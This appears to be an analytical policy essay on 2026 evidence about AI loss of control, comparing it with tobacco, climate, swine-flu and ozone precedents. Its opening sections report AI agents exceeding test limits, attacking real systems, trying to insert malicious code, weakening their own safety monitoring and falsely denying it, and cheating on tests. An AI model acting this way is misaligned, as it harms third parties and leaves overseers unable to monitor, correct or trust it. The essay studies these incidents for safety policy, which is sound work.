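Incidents outside the laboratory aren't open to the objection that they were staged, although many of the year's best-documented ones began in tests. In July, the UK institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left the internet on, because a real attacker would have it, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that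 in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents powered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic had already found incidents of its own. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth, which that search had missed, in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*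 (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from that model's misaligned actions was very low. METR wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The statement about public use is still true, since the January incident happened in a test. But apparently neither organisation knew about that incident in March, and a lack of known incidents is strong evidence of safety only if people have searched for them thoroughly.

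OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

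Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Smaller violations are common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute ran five leading models through cyber tests, 475 runs each, and counted how often they took shortcuts that broke the rules or fell outside the task. All five did, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

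### Misaligned goals or unreliable software?

None of these incidents was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. People stopped the agents, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that regaining control was extremely costly. The dispute is about whether the incidents make a real loss of control more likely.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", in a letter it later walked back. This reading has some merit. The testers had asked for an attack, switched off the safeguards and given the model false information about its surroundings. A model acting on false information can do harm without having misaligned goals. The agents also seem mostly to have been trying too hard to finish their tasks. A risk assessment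 that Anthropic wrote earlier in the year similarly describes "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", though Anthropic still rated the overall risk very low.

The UK incident is harder to explain that way, because the internet access was deliberate. The institute's researchers recreated the test in simulation to find out what had gone wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A simple misunderstanding doesn't explain that. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

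This also weakens the objection to contrived tests. If a model can wrongly treat real people as part of a simulation, how it treats simulated people is relevant to how it will treat real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

How much an incident should change someone's estimate depends on how much more often a dangerous model would cause one than a merely unreliable model would. With the same 10% starting chance that a model would undermine control, one attack on strangers in tests like these would raise the chance to 18% if dangerous models attacked twice as often as unreliable ones, and to 53% if they attacked ten times as often. People who call the incidents ordinary unreliability are in effect assuming a ratio close to one, but nobody has measured it.

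The two readings predict different things. If the trouble is poor understanding, more capable models should cause fewer incidents because they will make fewer mistakes about what they are allowed to do. If models pursue goals at other people's expense, greater capability alone won't reduce incidents, and it will make the remaining ones worse. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and the UK institute investigated, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Possible test awareness weakens the apparent support for the first reading and makes it harder to use the comparison that would help most to settle the argument.

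Some decisions don't depend on whether an agent was overzealous or had hidden aims. A hospital that loses its records is no better off in either case, and tighter permissions would help against both. The distinction matters much more for forecasts. Someone who worries about systems that resist shutdown should be more alarmed by the two cases of weakened monitoring than by the 19 cases as a whole, because monitoring is one of the ways people would notice that something had gone wrong. "Over-persistence" remains a plausible explanation even for those two cases. The false denial makes it less convincing, though models also give false accounts of much more trivial things.

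### Whether official bodies changed their assessments

In February, the main reason for reassurance was that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities. By July, when the UN panel presented its first findings, Bengio would no longer say that science could guarantee safety from more capable systems. The panel's account of the Hugging Face breach goes further by describing a real case that matches all three conditions from the February report, at a scale people could still contain.

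The panel's account makes it much harder to treat the three conditions as purely theoretical, though the panel did not say that loss of control had happened or was imminent. The difference in tone between the two projects probably reflects the events in between, not a change of leadership, since Bengio leads both.

After the July incident, the UK institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing at the end of September, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was a sensible precaution, but it meant that an incident relevant to loss of control reduced the supply of evidence about cyberattacks for several weeks.

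Other official responses are harder to interpret. Neither the EU's AI Office nor the American testing centre has published a new estimate of how likely loss of control is, and no government has agreed on a trigger for acting on the risk.

Unlike these bodies, the company Anthropic publishes an explicit risk rating. In February, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its broader estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic, whose models caused several of those incidents, therefore treated them as evidence of a higher risk.

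### What a claim of low risk rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with eight claims, most of which fit the three conditions. On capability, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. On propensity, it argues that known misalignment and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts would each do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. On deployment, it argues that monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model.

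Several layers of protection can make a risk small even if each is unreliable. If the capability claim, the propensity claims and the safeguards each had a 20% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be only 0.8%. But a model that recognised tests well could hide its capabilities and its misalignment at the same time. If one cause could make all three fail together, the chance could be as high as 20%. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

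METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

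Anthropic's claim therefore met a fairly modest standard of proof. Informed outsiders thought it more likely right than wrong, but that was not enough to rule out the danger. Under the standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 and weapons in 2025, METR's doubts would be a reason for stronger safeguards even if the claim was probably right. Anthropic could reply that a misaligned model might still be too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that defence depends entirely on the model's capability, which changes faster than the other conditions.

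The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. A company that can veto a review has more influence over the public evidence than a drug company has over a regulator's decision, even if it never uses the veto.

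METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times this year, covering both misalignment and the danger that AI might automate research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* addresses the R&D risk claims in the February report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) addresses those in the August report.

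| Anthropic's report | Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | METR agreed, but found some supporting claims weak |
| February 2026 | Automated R&D | Very low | METR thought the report did not adequately support this |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess |
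| August 2026 | Automated R&D | Low | METR agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR mostly accepted the ratings but doubted parts of the case for them. This position is coherent because a rating can be correct even if some of the arguments for it are weak. However, an official who reads only the ratings will feel more reassured than METR's reviewers were.

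Giving reviewers more access doesn't automatically give the public better evidence either. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the November review of R&D, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders could read a lighter review in full, but they couldn't see most of the evidence behind this more thorough one.

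The ratings also go out of date. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the company has since released more capable ones, including Mythos 5.2. If the July models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the assessment has to be repeated for each stronger model. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

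## What past cases show about acting early and waiting

Capable AI systems have existed for only a few years, so people on both sides of the evidence dilemma use older risks to make their arguments. Supporters of early action cite tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer, where industries asked for more proof while the harm grew. Critics of precaution cite cases such as a vaccination campaign against an epidemic that did not happen.

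### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

In the 1950s researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first federal regulation of the industry required companies to print a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

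*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger of smoking. They still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive said "Doubt is our product". They also fought stronger labels, such as the skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have required. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

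The weak federal rule also overrode tougher state measures. So the tobacco case supports both halves of the evidence dilemma, because waiting left smokers exposed and a poor early policy then blocked better ones.

It is hard to say how many people died because of the delay, since many smokers continued after they knew the risk. A 1998 legal settlement cost the four largest companies an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years, but that figure measures their liability, not the deaths. There is a better estimate for seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and the US road safety agency estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Multiplying that figure by the nine years of delay would not give the number of lives lost, because the 1968 rule applied to carmakers and did not make people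 wear the belts. As late as 1984, a poll found that 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

The oil industry also knew early about the risk its products posed. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, its trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possibly to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later modelled the warming themselves. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* that 63–83% of the company's projections were accurate. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after its task force heard that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, still thought the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

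The UK government's Stern Review estimated that ignoring climate change could cost 5% of GDP a year in the long term, or up to 20% with wider damage included, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. These figures compare acting with never acting, so they don't measure the cost of decades of delay. They also depend heavily on the weight given to losses far in the future.

Governments moved faster on the ozone layer. In 1974 chemists proposed that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. This is the best precedent for acting on a theory, although scientists had already reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

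Casper and colleagues see a common "Deny and Delay Playbook" in these debates: industries promote biased research that casts doubt on a risk, then tell the media that there isn't enough evidence to act. To show how familiar this sounds, they print the doctor's testimony, Singer's sentence, and a passage from the 2024 letter in which Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, leaving out the names so that readers have to guess who said what.

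The wording is strikingly similar, but the evidence differed. The doctor spoke after large studies had counted deaths among smokers, whereas nobody had died from an AI-assisted weapon when Lofgren wrote. The tobacco and oil cases show most clearly that companies can know about a danger and publicly deny it. That is a strong argument for making companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for restricting a product before anyone has evidence of harm.

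### When the epidemic did not come

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed 40–50 million people. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, experts feared the virus would return the next winter, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Ford later said people ought to "gamble on the side of caution".

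About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme, and the expected flu epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

The gamble was reasonable given what people knew in March. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. Under the earlier formula for choosing between acting and never acting, $135 million was worth spending if the chance of another pandemic was above about 2% for one as costly as 1957's, or 3.5% for one as costly as 1968's, assuming the vaccine would prevent the whole loss.

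Officials handled the choice between acting now and waiting much less well. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Others raised the serious objection that distribution would then take too long, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. The programme went ahead, although British researchers had meanwhile infected six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms.

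Precaution can also do harm by keeping something useful away from people. Irradiating food kills bacteria, but US regulators approved no new uses of it from the late 1960s until the early 1980s, after studies found ill effects in animals that ate irradiated food. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. According to US government estimates, irradiating 10% of poultry could have saved up to $50 million a year. Producers could also make food safer through better hygiene, which limited the loss.

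Some critics say that precaution has caused many deaths. In a 2001 speech called *How Precaution Kills*, Roger Bate linked the declining use of the insecticide DDT to the return of malaria. John Graham argued that precaution after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 stopped nuclear plant construction and left the United States dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already struggling with costs before the accident. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned nuclear projects and cancelled nine.

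This reply weakens Graham's account of the history but not the principle. If a rule does replace nuclear power with coal, the deaths from coal smoke count against the rule, even if nuclear accidents are a real danger.

### Counting the false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out how often precautionary regulation turns out to be unnecessary. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed this. They then checked each claim against scientific reviews, starting with those from international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

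A case counted as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner list all 88, and adding them up gives these totals:

| Conclusion | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
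| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but governments did not regulate | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Besides swine flu and food irradiation, the false alarms involved saccharin and a corn disease. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that saccharin doesn't affect people in the same way. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected a crop disease to return. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before.

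Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Only 4 of the 88 alleged false alarms they reviewed were confirmed as such, even though most of the cases came from four works by people who were looking for overreactions. This is good evidence that many famous "false alarms" were not false. But the review covers only precautions that someone had called mistaken, so it can't show what share of all precautions were mistaken. It also leaves out any harm that nobody noticed, such as the loss of a useful product that a company never developed because of a rule.

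The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Proving that something is harmless is so difficult that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, and governments had regulated every one, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the total. In effect, Hansen and colleagues held critics of precaution to the same demanding standard of proof that supporters of early action reject when critics apply it to risks.

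Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also argues that Hansen and colleagues labelled highly uncertain risks "real" on questionable grounds. For instance, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, which is why they published their list and method.

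A more basic limitation is that the count covers only whether a risk existed, while critics of a rule usually argue that it did more harm than good. Even if DDT was a real risk, restrictions on it may or may not have led to deaths from malaria. The count also excludes alarms that did harm without any regulation. For example, MMR vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell after a small study suggested a link between the vaccine and autism, even though health agencies kept recommending it.

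The case of nitrites shows that regulators can avoid trading one risk for another. Nitrites prevent botulism in cured meat but can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978, the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction, rather than banning nitrites. Nitrite levels in cured meat later fell to a fifth of their earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

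Hansen and Tickner also suggest that mistaken rules may do less lasting damage because people can catch them quickly. The swine flu programme did end within a year, but the pause on food irradiation lasted more than a decade. Hansen and Tickner believe that false alarms are rare compared with cases where governments acted too late. They may well be right, but nobody has counted late action by the same method. The first European Environment Agency volume on early warnings included only cases of late action, although its editors asked industry for examples of false alarms and received no suitable ones.

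### The ice that the climate panel left out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which inspired the International AI Safety Report, has also had to report on a risk it couldn't quantify. IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The range accounted for seawater expanding as it warms and ice melting on land. It left out the possibility that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would slide into the sea faster, although some of their glaciers had recently sped up.

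The panel explained that scientists understood these changes too poorly to estimate their likelihood. It said that if the flow increased in line with global temperature, the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres. The published range left out this increase and ended at 0.59 metres; including it would have raised the top to about 0.7–0.8 metres. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.

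The authors could instead have shown several rough estimates side by side, or presented their figures as a probable lower bound, according to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues in *Climate change prediction*. Several of those who made the original choice said in interviews that it was the best one possible with the information they had.

Planners can easily miss warnings in a report's text. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, think that some people may have planned only for the part of the rise shown in the 2007 tables. The panel's 2013 report gave a "likely" range and warned that a collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on those figures without help from one of the panel's authors. Four tried to allow for extra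 ice loss, but only one gave the panel's warning as a reason. Four also treated the likely range as having a 90% chance of being right, although the panel meant about 66%.

In 2021 the panel presented two ranges for sea-level rise together. One covered processes in which it had medium confidence, and a wider one, marked low confidence, included rapid ice loss. The blog RealClimate quotes the panel's statement that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high. An official AI report could do much the same by putting loss of control in the same table as cyberattacks and clearly labelling the weaker evidence. OpenAI's separate list of research categories is more like the panel's approach in 2007.

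Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". In 2001 the climate panel predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 a year. They think that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because they value restraint, and that they also fear being criticised for raising false alarms.

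In early 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, but a warm end to the winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the scientists of spreading panic. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 an Arctic ozone hole did open, comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

A climate scientist writing for RealClimate (2019) is unconvinced and thinks these examples show a preference for numbers over qualitative reasoning. Later comparisons fit that explanation fairly well. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that in 1996 the panel projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. The panel had underestimated melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so the total was close partly because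 other errors offset this one. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found good agreement across 96% of the ocean, though the projections tended to overestimate the rise from water added to the sea.

The clearest error in the projections was in the process scientists couldn't yet model, whereas a constant lean towards reassurance should have made the projections too low across the board. Demanding standards of proof can similarly push untested AI risks down a list. The two explanations are compatible, though, because a scientist who dislikes drama has an extra reason to leave out a frightening possibility that nobody has quantified. Thirty years of measurements also can't show whether the panel has judged the risk of a later collapse correctly.

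### What carries over to AI

Researchers could count deaths among smokers and measure carbon dioxide in the air. They can't count AI-assisted biological attacks or losses of control, because none has happened. This difference strengthens the case for requiring strong evidence, since the tobacco case shows the harm of ignoring good evidence but is little help in deciding whether to act on weak evidence. But harm that builds up slowly gives governments more than one chance. A country that discouraged smoking 20 years late could still save people who hadn't yet fallen ill, but it couldn't undo a sudden, irreversible catastrophe, which is a reason to act early. AI fraud is closer to tobacco, because people are already losing money to it and governments can act on harm that has happened.

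Swine flu is a closer precedent for acting on weak evidence of a catastrophe. The experts whom Ford consulted voted unanimously for vaccination, and they could reason from past pandemics, while forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable events to draw on. People who distrust such forecasts can fairly cite this case, though one false alarm can't show that the experts were wrong about the odds. The case supports measures that governments can suspend quickly and options like the stockpile, which would have let officials prepare without exposing 40 million people to a side effect.

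AI also offers more benefits than cigarettes did, so opponents of broad restrictions have a stronger case than the tobacco companies had. Too much restriction may delay medicines or better software security. Fossil fuels are a better comparison, since societies depended on them and replacing them was expensive. Hansen and Tickner found that mistaken rules do less damage when people have alternatives. A company that loses access to one AI model can often use another, but a rule covering every advanced model would leave it with only weaker ones. These concerns apply little to disclosure rules, which don't take any product away.

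Climate scientists could also make good forecasts because they understood much of the physics, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. But the missing ice shows that a risk can be serious even when there is no good model of it.

Tobacco companies denied the danger of their products for decades, while many AI developers publish safety frameworks and warn about theirs. This makes it less plausible that AI developers are simply concealing the risks. But they still decide which test results outsiders can see, so there is still a case for independent checks.

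*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also covers the early internet, which is closer to AI in some ways. By 1976 researchers had documented 339 computer crimes and warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself beyond his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became much harder to fix as businesses and the public came to depend on the network.

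This case helps supporters of early action, because the software escaped its maker's control and the internet's design became entrenched. Opponents can reply that the internet's early openness also made it useful, and that officials in 1976 might have written security rules for a network that looked nothing like the later one. Morris's program was a clear warning before anything worse happened, so the evidence came in time for reforms, which governments mostly failed to make.
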